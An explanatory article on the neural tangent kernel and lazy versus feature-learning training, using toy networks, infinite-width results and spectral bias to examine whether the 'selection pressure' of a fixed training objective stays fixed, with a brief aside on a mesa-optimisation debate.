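# Lazy training, the neural tangent kernel and whether selection pressure stays fixed

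## What it means for training pressure to stay fixed

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until the outputs fit some data. In lazy training, the network fits the data even though its parameters and the quantities it computes between input and output hardly change from their initial values. Researchers describe this with the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how far a training step on one moves the network's output on the other. The kernel stays close to its initial value throughout lazy training. Outside lazy training it changes, so the same error can produce different corrections early and late in training.

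People in AI safety often say that a training objective puts "selection pressure" on a network. Whether that pressure stays fixed when the objective does depends on what "pressure" means and, on at least one reading, on whether the kernel changes during training.

### From a step in the parameters to a change in the function

A network with parameters θ maps an input x to an output f(x), which for simplicity is a single number. The training data are pairs of an input xᵢ and a target yᵢ. A loss function compares each output with its target, commonly using half the squared error, ½(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², and the total loss is the sum over the training examples. The gradient of the total loss points in the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises the loss fastest. Gradient descent repeatedly computes this gradient and takes a small step in the opposite direction.

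The derivative of the loss on example i with respect to the output f(xᵢ), written ℓ′ᵢ, also matters. For half the squared error, ℓ′ᵢ is the residual f(xᵢ) − yᵢ, which is positive when the output is too high and negative when it is too low.

If the steps are very small, one can treat training as continuous motion in time t. Writing ∇f(x) for the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, the chain rule gives the motion of the parameters and then the motion of the output on any input x:

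dθ/dt = − Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢ ∇f(xᵢ)

df(x)/dt = ∇f(x) · dθ/dt

Substituting the first line into the second gives the function-space equation:

df(x)/dt = − Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) ℓ′ᵢ, where Kₜ(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

Kₜ is the neural tangent kernel at time t, the inner product of the parameter gradients at two inputs. Halverson (2026) derives the same equation in three lines in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*. His version includes a learning rate and averages over the examples instead of summing, which changes only the unit of time.

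Suppose a network estimates house prices and trains on a single house, x₁. The house next door, x₂, is not in the training data. If K(x₁, x₁) = 4, K(x₂, x₁) = 3 and the current estimate for x₁ is too high by 0.5, then the estimate for x₁ falls at a rate of 4 × 0.5 = 2 per unit of time, and the estimate for x₂ falls at a rate of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5. If K(x₂, x₁) were 0, the estimate for x₂ would not change, and if it were negative, the estimate would rise. The kernel therefore measures how similar two inputs are, in the sense that changing the same parameters in the same way moves both outputs.

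Both equations hold under gradient descent with small steps for any network whose output is differentiable in its parameters, even if the network is narrow or its kernel changes. The kernel generally does change, because the gradients ∇f depend on θ, which training updates. The simplest exception is a model that is linear in its parameters, such as ordinary linear regression, where ∇f(x) does not depend on θ.

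### One rule for the parameters, possibly many for the function

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of a deep learning system as an architecture, a dataset, an objective and an update equation, and observes that researchers can write down or record all of it, including every weight and gradient. Plain gradient descent on a fixed loss also uses the same update equation at every step, computing the gradient at the current θ and moving against it. This is true whether or not the network learns new internal features, so the update rule in parameter space does not distinguish lazy training from any other kind.

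The difference appears when one asks what the current *function* implies about the next one. A network with four parameters is enough to show it. Let the input be a pair of numbers (u, v) and let the network compute

f(u, v) = a·b·u + c·d·v

Network A has a = b = c = d = 1. Network B has a = 2, b = ½, c = d = 1. Both compute u + v, so their outputs are identical on every input. We train each on two examples, (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with target 3. Both networks initially output 1 on each example, so each network has a residual of −2 per example and a total loss of 4.

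A and B have different kernels. The kernel is a² + b² for the first example with itself, c² + d² for the second with itself, and zero between the two examples. For A, both nonzero values are 2, so both outputs rise at a rate of 4. For B, they are 4.25 and 2, so the first output rises at a rate of 8.5 and the second at 4. A moment later, A and B no longer compute the same function, although they started with the same function and had the same loss, data and update equation.

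A linear model, f(u, v) = w₁u + w₂v, cannot behave like this because its kernel is always u·u′ + v·v′. Whenever it computes u + v and is trained on those two targets, both outputs rise at a rate of 2, regardless of how training got there. If the kernel is fixed, the current function alone determines what happens next, but if the kernel changes, one also has to know which of the many parameter settings that produce that function the network is in.

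"Fixed kernel" here means a kernel that does not change during a training run. Two networks of ordinary size could each keep their initial kernel and still have different kernels, because their random starting weights differ. Halverson notes that this difference disappears in the infinitely wide limit, where the kernel depends only on the distribution of the initial weights.

The restriction to *plain* gradient descent matters too. Most large networks train with optimisers such as Adam, which rescales each parameter's step using a running record of past gradients. If a matrix M does the rescaling, the same chain-rule argument gives ∇f(x)ᵀ M ∇f(x′) in place of the kernel, and this can change as M changes, even if the gradients ∇f stay fixed. Momentum makes each step depend on earlier ones, and a learning-rate schedule scales all the parameters' steps together. So for practical optimisers,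 "the rule in parameter space never changes" is true only if the state includes the optimiser's memory and its schedule.

### Where "selection pressure" comes from, and an objection

The term "selection pressure" comes from biology, where it means any environmental influence that raises or lowers reproductive success in part of a population. Population geneticists usually express its strength as a selection coefficient. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, borrowed the term to discuss the kinds of networks that training tends to produce.

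The post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* is typical of the usage. It responds to an argument about mesa-optimisation, the worry that training might produce a network which itself searches for ways to reach a goal of its own. According to the argument, a search over programs will select for search processes with simple objectives, because these are more compact than the alternatives. The post replies that this is much weaker when the programs all use a fixed amount of compute and nothing pushes strongly for short descriptions, as with gradient descent in current deep learning. It adds that nobody really knows what shape of program gradient descent selects for in realistic settings, but, like the argument it disputes, it assumes that gradient descent selects for something.

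One objection is that "selection pressure" is a metaphor when applied to gradient descent, and that it implies a competition that never happens. On Richard Lewontin's standard account, natural selection needs a population whose members vary, whose variants differ in survival and reproduction, and whose offspring resemble their parents. Gradient descent has only one network, and it computes each step directly instead of trying out alternatives and rejecting some.

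The objection describes the mechanism correctly, but the mechanism affects the resulting motion less than one might expect. In *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020) analysed a procedure that does choose among variants, though it needs no population. It adds an independent Gaussian random number, of variance σ², to every parameter of one network. If the loss does not rise, it keeps the mutant. If the loss rises by ΔU, it keeps the mutant with probability e^(−βΔU) and otherwise goes back to the parent, where β sets how strict the test is. They proved that, as the mutations become small, the parameters follow gradient descent with learning rate βσ²/2, plus Gaussian white noise. Averaging over many independent runs removes the noise and leaves plain gradient descent. In the strictest version, which accepts only mutants that do not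 raise the loss, the average motion still follows the gradient's direction, but its speed no longer depends on how steep the loss is.

This answers the objection for small steps and one lineage, but it does not make gradient descent equivalent to evolution in general. Whitelam and colleagues exclude schemes in which populations of networks communicate or mutations change the architecture. Biological populations also have recombination, and fitness that depends on what the rest of the population is doing. The noise in their procedure comes from random mutation, whereas in ordinary stochastic gradient descent it comes from estimating the gradient on a random batch of the data.

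The part of the objection that matters for alignment arguments still holds. Gradient descent and the mutate-and-test procedure both respond to the loss near the current parameters. Neither compares all the networks that would achieve low loss and chooses X from among them, as "training selects for X" can suggest. A network with excellent loss has no influence on training if every path to it from the current parameters first increases the loss. A usable notion of pressure therefore has to be local and describe what training is doing to the network now.

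### What the biological analogy gets right

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, comes closest to a formal version of the analogy. His starting point, the Price equation, is an identity that evolutionary biologists use to split the change in a population's average trait into parts. From it he obtains a general form for an update:

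Δθ = M f + b + ξ

Here f is the force, typically the slope of performance with respect to the parameters. M is the metric, a matrix that determines how far a given force moves the parameters in each direction. The bias b includes terms such as momentum, and ξ is noise. Plain gradient descent has a constant metric that treats all parameters alike. In natural selection, f contains the slopes of fitness with respect to each trait and M is the covariance matrix of the traits in the population, which gives the Lande equation.

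Frank says the law is a way of partitioning change and makes no empirical claim, so it cannot show that gradient descent is a form of selection. But it does separate the strength of selection from the variation that selection acts on, and the word "pressure" can refer to either. A population with almost no variation in a trait will barely respond to selection on it, however strong the selection. If a breeder breeds only from the tallest tenth of each of two herds every year, average height will increase faster in the herd with more heritable variation in height, even though the breeder uses the same criterion for both.

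The function-space equation also has this form. The loss derivatives ℓ′ᵢ act as the force, with the sign reversed because training lowers the loss, and the kernel acts as the metric. If we mutate every parameter by a small independent Gaussian amount of variance σ², as in the procedure above, the output on x changes to first order by ∇f(x) · ε, where ε is the list of mutations. The covariance between the changes at x and at x′ is then σ²K(x, x′). So the kernel is, up to a constant, the covariance matrix of the variation in *functions* produced by random changes to the parameters. A kernel that changes during training on a fixed loss therefore corresponds to a change in the herd's variation while the breeder's criterion stays the same.

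### Three things that could stay fixed

There seems to be no agreed formal definition of selection pressure for a network trained by gradient descent. The working definitions below were coined for the comparison of cases that follows, and other authors may well use "pressure" differently.

The **function-space rule** maps the function a network currently computes to the direction and speed of that function's change during training. For a fixed loss and dataset, the rule stays fixed unless the kernel changes in a way that affects the outputs. Networks A and B above had different function-space rules.

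The other two terms rely on the idea of a function component. On n training examples, the kernel is an n-by-n matrix, and each of its eigenvectors is a pattern of outputs across the examples. If the residual exactly matches one of these patterns, training with squared error initially shrinks it at a rate proportional to that pattern's eigenvalue, without affecting the other patterns. For A and B, each pattern can involve just one of the two examples, because the kernel between them is zero.

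The **push** on a component is how fast training is changing it at a given moment. For squared error, the push is the component's eigenvalue times the size of the residual along that component. In network B the pushes are 8.5 and 4.

A component's **share of the push** is the fraction of the total push it receives. In network A each component gets half, while in network B the first gets 68 per cent and the second 32 per cent.

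One of these can change while another stays fixed. Even with a fixed kernel, the push on a component fades as its residual shrinks, and the shares shift because the error shrinks faster in components with large eigenvalues. In a lazy network, a fixed loss function therefore means a fixed rule, but not a fixed push or share. In network A, the rule changes while the shares stay fixed. As it trains, a·b and c·d both grow from 1 towards 3, and both kernel values grow from 2 towards 6. The function-space rule changes by a factor of three, yet each component receives half the push throughout.

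When the kernel changes during training, its eigenvectors usually change too, so it becomes unclear what counts as "the same component" early and late in training. One can instead fix a reference set of patterns, such as the eigenvectors of the initial kernel or patterns taken from the task, and measure the training pressure along those. The measurements then depend somewhat on which set is chosen.

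### Lazy and feature-learning regimes

The **lazy regime**, also known as the kernel regime, is training in which the kernel stays close to its initial value. The network then behaves like its linearised model, the first-order Taylor expansion in the parameters around the starting point θ₀:

f_lin(x) = f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

This model is linear in θ but can be arbitrarily nonlinear in x, so a lazy network can still fit complicated data. The term "lazy" comes from Lénaïc Chizat and collaborators. Simon and colleagues explain that such a network learns because negligible changes to each weight and each hidden representation add up to a substantial change in the output. Very wide networks behave this way under a standard scaling of their weights. Halverson regards the result as a defect of the theory, since with a frozen kernel "nothing happening inside the network during training affects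 the evolution", and he doubts that this can be what makes deep learning work.

In the **feature-learning regime**, which many authors call rich, the internal representations change substantially and the kernel changes with them. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts as feature learning. Simon and colleagues report agreement only that, at a minimum, the hidden activations on a given input must move away from their initial values. They compare the two regimes to a material under stress. A small force deforms the material elastically without changing its internal structure, while a larger one deforms it plastically and rearranges that structure.

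Real networks fall between the extremes, and the kernel's rate of change can vary within one run, fast at first and then slower as the kernel settles. One can also linearise a network around weights shaped by earlier training, instead of random ones, and ask whether further training stays close to that linearisation. A language model can therefore be in different regimes at different stages of training.

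Each case raises three questions. The first is whether the kernel changes during training, and if so, whether it changes only in overall size or also shifts towards different patterns. The second is whether the parameter-space rule, the function-space rule or only the loss stays fixed. The third is what still changes in the push or in how it is divided. An infinitely wide network trained on squared error is the easiest case to begin with, because these questions have exact answers there.

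## An infinitely wide network trained on squared error

Nobody can train an infinitely wide network, but we can study what training converges to as networks get wider. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) did this in *Neural Tangent Kernel* for fully connected networks, in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They proved that as the hidden layers grow, with the depth fixed, the kernel converges to a definite function of two inputs and stays there during training. A network with one hidden layer is enough to show why.

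### Why the kernel hardly moves

Let the hidden layer have n units (from here on n is the width, not the number of examples), and let the input x be a single number:

f(x) = (1/√n) Σᵢ vᵢ σ(wᵢx)

Here σ is a smooth nonlinear function such as tanh. Each wᵢ starts as a random draw from a standard normal distribution, and each vᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. To keep the algebra short, only the wᵢ are trained, a simplification taken from *On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020).

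At the start, the sum has n terms of order 1 with random signs, so its typical size is √n. The factor 1/√n brings the output to order 1 at any width. With this factor, the output's derivative with respect to a single weight wᵢ is (1/√n) vᵢ σ′(wᵢx) x, which is of order 1/√n.

Now train on one example x₁ with residual r.

1. Weight wᵢ moves at the rate −r (1/√n) vᵢ σ′(wᵢx₁) x₁. The time needed to fit the example does not grow with n, so each weight moves by order n^(−1/2) in total.
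2. Multiplying this rate by the derivative gives the weight's effect on the output, −r (1/n) σ′(wᵢx₁)² x₁². The random sign vᵢ has appeared twice and cancelled. All n contributions therefore point the same way, and together they move the output by order 1.
3. The kernel is K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ σ′(wᵢx) σ′(wᵢx′) x x′, an average over the hidden units. If each weight moves by order n^(−1/2), each term in the average changes by that order, and so the average changes by at most that order.

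Ignoring constants, at width 10,000 each weight moves by about 0.01, which changes the output by about 0.0001. Ten thousand of these changes add up to 1, while the kernel changes by at most 0.01.

That bound is pessimistic for this network. The change in each term of the kernel is proportional to vᵢ, which now appears only once, so the first-order changes have random signs and mostly cancel, leaving a change of order 1/n. In *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) proved that in deeper networks, with small enough steps, the change in the kernel and the gap between the network and its linearised model both stay of order n^(−1/2) throughout training. But when they trained networks with three hidden layers, at a range of widths, for 131,072 steps on 128 images of handwritten digits, they measured a kernel change closer to 1/n.

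### A closed rule, and where training ends

Write f for the list of outputs on the training examples, y for the list of targets and K for the kernel matrix. With K constant, the function-space equation for squared error and its solution are

df/dt = −K (f − y)

fₜ = y + e^(−Kt) (f₀ − y)

Unlike with networks A and B, we can predict the function's next change from the current function without knowing the weights, and we can write down the whole course of training at initialisation. The parameter-space rule and the function-space rule both stay fixed, and the push changes only because the residuals shrink.

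The same calculation gives the final output on an input x outside the training set:

f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X is the list of training inputs. In the house-price example, K(x₁, x₁) was 4, K(x₂, x₁) was 3, and the estimate for x₁ was too high by 0.5. If the kernel stays fixed, training ends when the estimate for x₁ has fallen by 0.5. By then the estimate for the house next door has fallen by ¾ × 0.5 = 0.375.

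This is kernel regression, a method much older than the neural tangent kernel. It predicts the value at a new input by taking a weighted sum of that input's kernel similarities to the training inputs, with weights chosen to fit the training data exactly. The formula requires K to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues proved that the limiting kernel meets this condition for distinct inputs on a sphere, provided the nonlinearity is not a polynomial and the network has at least one hidden layer. The formula also includes the network's starting function, so two networks with different random seeds can make different predictions on new inputs even after both have fit the training data exactly.

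The formulas describe some real networks well. Lee and colleagues trained 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, and found that the average and spread of their outputs changed during training as predicted. They also trained a wide residual network, a standard type of image classifier, on all 50,000 training images in the CIFAR-10 dataset, and its linearised model closely matched it. These networks were unusually wide, and the learning rates were deliberately small. The discrepancy grew with dataset size and shrank with width.

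### Fixed in time, or the same for every seed

In the one-hidden-layer network, the kernel differs more between seeds than it changes during training. Its initial value is an average of n independent random terms, so it varies between seeds by order n^(−1/2), while training changes it by only about 1/n. At width 10,000, ignoring constants, the kernel varies by roughly 1 per cent between seeds and 0.01 per cent over a run.

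Lee and colleagues found that a finite network's own initial kernel predicted its training better than the infinite-width kernel did, because the network stayed closer to its own starting point than to the average over seeds.

At infinite width, the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights determine the kernel, so two runs with different seeds follow the same rule in function space. They still start from different functions because the initial output is random. A kernel that is constant in time is enough to keep the pressure fixed within one run. Agreement between seeds matters for claims about what an architecture and a loss favour across initialisations.

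### Small curvature rather than small movement

Liu and colleagues argue that the usual explanation of the constant kernel, that the weights barely move, is wrong, or at least depends on how one measures movement. Each of the n weights in the example moves by order n^(−1/2), so the squared length of the total movement is of order n × (1/n) = 1, which does not shrink with width. The weight vector has to move this far because the gradient's length is of order 1 and the output must change by order 1.

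What does shrink is the curvature. The Hessian of the output, its matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights, measures how quickly the gradient ∇f changes as the weights move. In the one-hidden-layer network the Hessian is diagonal, with entries (1/√n) vᵢ σ″(wᵢx) x², so its largest effect in any direction is of order n^(−1/2). The gradient changes very little over a distance of order 1, and therefore so does the kernel. Liu and colleagues extend the argument to deep, convolutional and residual networks whose narrowest hidden layer is wide. They also point out that a kernel is exactly constant if and only if the model is linear in its parameters. (Rescaling a small network's output makes it lazy by a different route, which does not need a small Hessian.)

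Their best evidence is a wide network that loses its constant kernel although its weights move exactly as before. If the output f is passed through a nonlinear function φ, the chain rule gives a new kernel, φ′(f(x)) φ′(f(x′)) K(x, x′), where K is the original kernel. K is nearly constant, but φ′(f(x)) changes by order 1 at any width as the output moves from its starting value to its target. To test this, they trained networks of 30 to 1,000,000 units on 60 artificial data points in three classes. They computed the kernel before and after a softmax, which turns a classifier's raw outputs, or logits, into probabilities. The kernel of the logits came closer to constant as width grew, but with the same weights, the kernel of the probabilities changed substantially at every width.

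The function-space rule stays fixed here. The derivatives of the softmax depend only on the probabilities, so the current probabilities and the fixed K determine the new kernel, and knowing the current function is still enough to predict the next change. A constant kernel is therefore sufficient but not necessary for a fixed rule. For the same reason, tests of whether a classifier is lazy should measure the kernel on its logits.

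The kernel changes more during training when a narrow layer sits between wide ones. Liu and colleagues put a bottleneck of 3 to 1,000 units between layers of 10,000 units. The kernel changed a great deal when the bottleneck was narrow, and the change fell roughly as one over the square root of the bottleneck's width. In general, you can't work out what the bottleneck computes from the network's output, so the current function no longer determines the rule. Gradient descent can still fit the data, because convergence requires the kernel to stay well away from singular, which is a weaker condition than staying constant.

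### Depth against width

All these results assume a fixed depth as the width grows. Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, let both grow. They studied fully connected networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, and found that the key quantity is the ratio of the depth d to the width n.

For a single input x, they compared the average of K(x, x)² over random initialisations with the square of the average of K(x, x). If every initialisation gave the same kernel, the ratio would be 1. They showed that the ratio scales as e^(5d/n), up to constant factors, where d is the network's depth and n is its width. The exponential is about 1.05 for a network a hundred times wider than it is deep, and about 148 for one as deep as it is wide.

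Their result for training concerns the first step on a single example. Per unit of learning rate, the average relative change in K(x, x) scales as

(d² / (n n₀)) e^(5d/n)

where n₀ is the number of input dimensions. At fixed depth this falls as 1/n, in agreement with the rate above. If depth, width and input dimension all grow in proportion, it does not fall at all. So a network can have endlessly many units in every layer and still not approach a fixed kernel.

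I would not apply these formulas directly to a modern deep network, because they cover one kernel entry and one training step and leave out residual connections, which most very deep networks use. Hanin and Nica note that fully connected ReLU networks train stably only when d/n is fairly small. They conjecture that networks with a small but non-zero ratio learn features weakly.

### How the training procedure can break the rule

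The rule therefore stays fixed only if the network has fixed depth, no narrow hidden layer, and the 1/√n scaling. Under other scalings, such as muP, an infinitely wide network can still learn features. Training also needs small steps, no weight decay, an optimiser without memory, a loss that lets the weights settle, and unchanging data.

Step size matters because the equations above treat training as continuous motion. Suppose there is one example, the kernel has the value λ, and each step has size η. With λ fixed, a step multiplies the residual by 1 − ηλ. If η is greater than 2/λ, this factor is below −1, so the error grows at every step and a linear model diverges. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, showed that a wide network can converge anyway, because its kernel falls. They analysed f = (1/√n) v·u, where u and v are lists of n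 weights, with input 1 and target 0. The kernel is λ = (‖u‖² + ‖v‖²)/n, and the exact updates are

new f = (1 − ηλ + η²f²/n) f

new λ = λ + (ηf²/n)(ηλ − 4)

When f is of order 1, the terms divided by n are negligible and λ stays fixed. But with n = 10,000 and η = 1.5, starting from λ = 2 and f = 1, the output at first roughly doubles in size and flips sign at each step, reaching about −57 after seven steps. By then f²/n is no longer small, and since ηλ − 4 is negative, λ drops to about 0.26 one step later. It settles near 0.15, where 1 − ηλ is between −1 and 1, so the error shrinks to zero.

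Lewkowycz and colleagues call this the catapult effect. In their model it occurs for step sizes between 2/λ₀ and 4/λ₀, where λ₀ is the initial kernel's value or, with several examples, its largest eigenvalue. In ReLU networks trained on images, the upper limit was nearer 12/λ₀, and the best test accuracy often came from step sizes above 2/λ₀. The effect persists at greater width. The number of steps before the kernel drops grows only as the logarithm of n, and the boundary at 2/λ₀ becomes sharper as width grows, according to *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023). In one experiment by Lewkowycz and colleagues, however, the rule changed only briefly and was then nearly fixed again, since a model linearised after the tenth step matched the real network's final accuracy for step sizes up to about 4/λ₀. Most of this evidence concerns squared error, though *Implicit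 bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports a similar effect for linear classifiers under logistic and exponential losses, depending on how the classes separate.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, changes the kernel more slowly but for as long as training lasts. If the network just described is very wide, a decay rate μ makes its kernel shrink as e^(−2μt). Adding width does not prevent this, because how far the decay moves each weight does not depend on n. The effect is small if training ends well before time 1/μ. Penalising the weights' distance from their initial values, instead of their size, avoids the problem.

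Momentum and Adam both keep a memory of past gradients, but momentum departs less from plain gradient descent. Lee and colleagues extended the linearisation result to momentum, so the kernel stays constant, but the next change in the function depends on how fast the function is already changing. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. On a single example, each weight's gradient is the residual times a fixed number. If Adam's memory is very short, the division cancels the size of the residual, and the output approaches the target at constant speed however small the remaining error. If the memory is longer, the speed depends on past errors, so two networks with the same function and the same ∇f can change differently because one had larger recent errors.

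With squared error, the weights can converge because the residual reaches zero at a finite output. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, keeps falling as the logit of the correct class grows relative to the others, so the weights keep changing. The theorem of Jacot and colleagues covers any period over which the accumulated training signal stays bounded as the width grows. This includes any fixed duration of cross-entropy training, but not unlimited training at a fixed width. For a single example and a fixed kernel, the logit grows only as the logarithm of time, so a very wide network might take a very long time to leave the lazy regime this way. Narrower networks can leave it sooner. Lee and colleagues found that the gap between a network and its linearised model grew much larger late in training if the two had already separated before the logits began to grow steadily.

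Changing the data does not change the kernel. Jacot and colleagues allow the training signal to come from elsewhere, even from a second network that is itself training, and K(x, x′) stays fixed for every pair of inputs. But the function-space equation sums over the training examples, so new examples bring new terms. Suppose that halfway through training we replace the house x₁ with another house, x₃, for which K(x₂, x₃) = −1. An estimate that was too high for x₁ pulled the estimate for x₂ down, whereas an estimate that is too high for x₃ pushes the estimate for x₂ up. A network can therefore respond quite differently after a change of data without having learned any new features.

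## The same fixed kernel, one function component at a time

Even in an infinitely wide network trained on squared error, where the function-space rule never changes, training's push shifts from function components with large kernel eigenvalues to those with small ones. Tracking each component separately shows when this happens and how to distinguish it from a shift caused by a changing kernel.

### One decay rate per component

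Let u₁, u₂, … be the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix K on the training data, each of length 1, with eigenvalues λ₁, λ₂, … Any list of residuals is a sum of these eigenvectors. Write rᵢ for the amount of uᵢ in that sum. Taking the inner product of df/dt = −K(f − y) with uᵢ gives

drᵢ/dt = −λᵢ rᵢ, so rᵢ(t) = rᵢ(0) e^(−λᵢt)

Each component's residual therefore shrinks at a constant proportional rate, λᵢ, and the push, λᵢ|rᵢ|, fades with it.

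Suppose a network estimates the prices of two similar houses, and its kernel values are K(x₁, x₁) = K(x₂, x₂) = 0.55 and K(x₁, x₂) = 0.45. The kernel has a shared component, where both estimates are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, and a difference component, where they are wrong by the same amount in opposite directions. The shared component's eigenvalue is 0.55 + 0.45 = 1, and the difference component's is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.1. A training step on either house moves both estimates almost equally, so training corrects a shared error quickly and a difference slowly.

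If both components start with a residual of 1, training goes as follows.

| Time | Shared residual | Difference residual | Shared push | Difference push | Difference component's share of the push | Its share of the fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 9% | 9% |
| 1.28 | 0.278 | 0.880 | 0.278 | 0.088 | 24% | 50% |
| 2.56 | 0.077 | 0.774 | 0.077 | 0.077 | 50% | 91% |
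| 5 | 0.007 | 0.607 | 0.007 | 0.061 | 90% | 99.9% |

The shared component receives 91 per cent of the push at the start. The two pushes are equal when e^(−t) = 0.1 e^(−0.1t), at t = ln 10 / 0.9 ≈ 2.56, and by t = 5 the difference component receives 90 per cent. The push on the difference component never grows, and its share rises only because the shared error shrinks faster.

In the last column, the emphasis shifts earlier, at t = ln 10 / 1.8 ≈ 1.28, because the loss falls at the rate Σᵢ λᵢrᵢ², where each component's contribution depends on the square of its residual. This sum is also the squared length of the loss gradient in parameter space, so anyone who tracks gradient norms will see the earlier crossover. Between 1.28 and 2.56, most of the movement in the outputs is shared, while most of the fall in loss comes from the difference. Neither measure is the right one in general. The proportional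 rates stay at 1 and 0.1, so by that measure there is no shift. Anyone who claims that pressure moved from one thing to another at a certain time therefore needs to say which measure they are using.

The shift can make an individual output reverse direction. With these starting residuals, the estimate for the first house is too high by 1.41 and the estimate for the second is exactly right. Training lowers both estimates until, at t = 2.56, the second is 0.49 too low, and then the second rises back toward the correct value. Someone who saw only the outputs might mistake this reversal for a change in the objective.

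### A schedule fixed in advance, and a test

Every number in the table follows from the kernel and the initial residuals, so we can compute the whole schedule of shifts before the first training step. This isn't possible in general when the kernel changes. Deep linear networks, for example, also learn components in sequence, but partly because their kernel grows along each component as they learn it.

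The components also do not interact, because the equation for rᵢ contains no other component's residual. If we change the two house prices so that the network starts with no shared error, the difference still decays as e^(−0.1t).

One can therefore test for fixed pressure under squared error by training a network twice from the same initial weights and comparing the two runs. The second run uses targets that remove the initial error in one component. If the paths of the other components differ between runs by more than the finite step size can explain, the function-space rule did not stay fixed.

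The three-weight network f(u, v) = a(bu + cv) fails the test. Suppose it starts with a = b = 1 and c = 0, and is trained on (1, 0) with target 3 and (0, 1) with target 1. The kernel between the two examples is zero at first, so each example is a component. But both outputs depend on a, so when fitting (1, 0) raises a, the network learns (0, 1) faster. By the end of training, the kernel value for (0, 1) has risen from 1 to about 3.5. If the target for (1, 0) is instead 1, which the network already outputs, the kernel value for (0, 1) rises only to about 2.1 and the error on (0, 1) shrinks more slowly.

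A network can pass the test even if its rule changes during training. Network A from the first section passes because its two components have separate weights, yet its kernel triples in size during training. Showing that the rule is fixed also requires checking that each residual decays at a constant proportional rate, which it does not in network A.

Jacot and colleagues ran a related experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Using 512 images and a network of width 10,000, they found that the three leading components of the kernel had eigenvalues of 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. The first component is almost the same output on every image, which explains its large eigenvalue. At these rates, the errors along the three components would take about 22, 930 and 1,280 units of time to shrink by a factor of e. They then set the target equal to the network's initial function plus a multiple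 of the second component. If the components do not interact, the outputs should move in a straight line towards this target without creating errors in any other component. Among networks of width 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the wider ones stayed closer to the line.

However, a narrow network could leave the line either because its kernel changes during training or because its initial kernel has different eigenvectors from the wide network's. The deviation alone does not show which. The narrow networks also converged faster than the theory predicted. Jacot and colleagues suggest this happened because the networks' kernels grew during training, as they had seen in another experiment.

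### Which components come first

The network learns the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first, and for many common networks these patterns vary slowly across the inputs. The resulting tendency to fit smooth patterns before rapidly varying ones is called spectral bias. According to *Spectral methods* (2026), two groups observed it at about the same time, and one called it the F-Principle.

In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2018), the other group, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues, trained a six-layer ReLU network with 256 units per layer on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, and so on up to 50. The data were 200 evenly spaced points between 0 and 1. The network fitted the low frequencies first, even when the amplitudes rose with frequency, from 0.1 to 1, so that the largest errors were at the highest frequencies.

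A fixed kernel whose eigenvalues fall with frequency would give this result. Rahaman and colleagues divided each fitted amplitude by its target amplitude, which gives the proportion learned. Starting from zero, a component with eigenvalue λ has learned the proportion 1 − e^(−λt) by time t, whatever its amplitude. If the target wave is ten times larger, the fitted amplitude grows ten times as fast but has ten times as far to grow.

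The experiment does not show that the kernel was fixed, though. Rahaman and colleagues explained their result by how weights grow, not by the neural tangent kernel. They argued that a ReLU network needs large weights to represent high frequencies and that weights grow only gradually. They also found that the norm of each layer's weight matrix increased as the network fitted the faster waves. A network of this size may well have left the lazy regime.

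Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019) later proved, in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, that the training of lazy networks decomposes along the eigenfunctions of the neural tangent kernel, each converging at a rate set by its eigenvalue. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's counterpart of sine waves, and wide networks learn the low-degree ones more easily.

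The strength of the bias depends on the nonlinearity. According to *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026), the eigenvalues fall as a power of the frequency with ReLU units and exponentially with infinitely smooth units. Suppose the eigenvalue at frequency k is 1/k³ in one network and e^(−k) in another. Frequency 20 then takes 8,000 times as long to learn as frequency 1 in the first network, and about 180 million times as long in the second. In principle, there is still fixed pressure on the frequency-20 component in the second network, but nobody will train for long enough to see its effect.

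The same eigenvalues govern how many examples a network needs. In *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020) assumed that training runs to completion and found that each additional example reduces the error on new inputs by a larger percentage in components with larger eigenvalues. On a sphere in many dimensions, learning therefore happens in distinct stages as the dataset grows, and a network begins to learn harmonics of a given degree when the number of examples is comparable to the number of independent harmonics of that degree. In 30 dimensions there are 30 of degree 1, 464 of degree 2 and about 40,000 of degree 4.

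Their formulas matched experiments with ReLU networks of finite width. One four-layer network with 500 units per hidden layer needed more than 200 examples to learn a target of degree 2, and it did not learn a target of degree 4 at any dataset size they tried. The formulas also predicted the total error of a network trained on subsets of 8,000 MNIST images.

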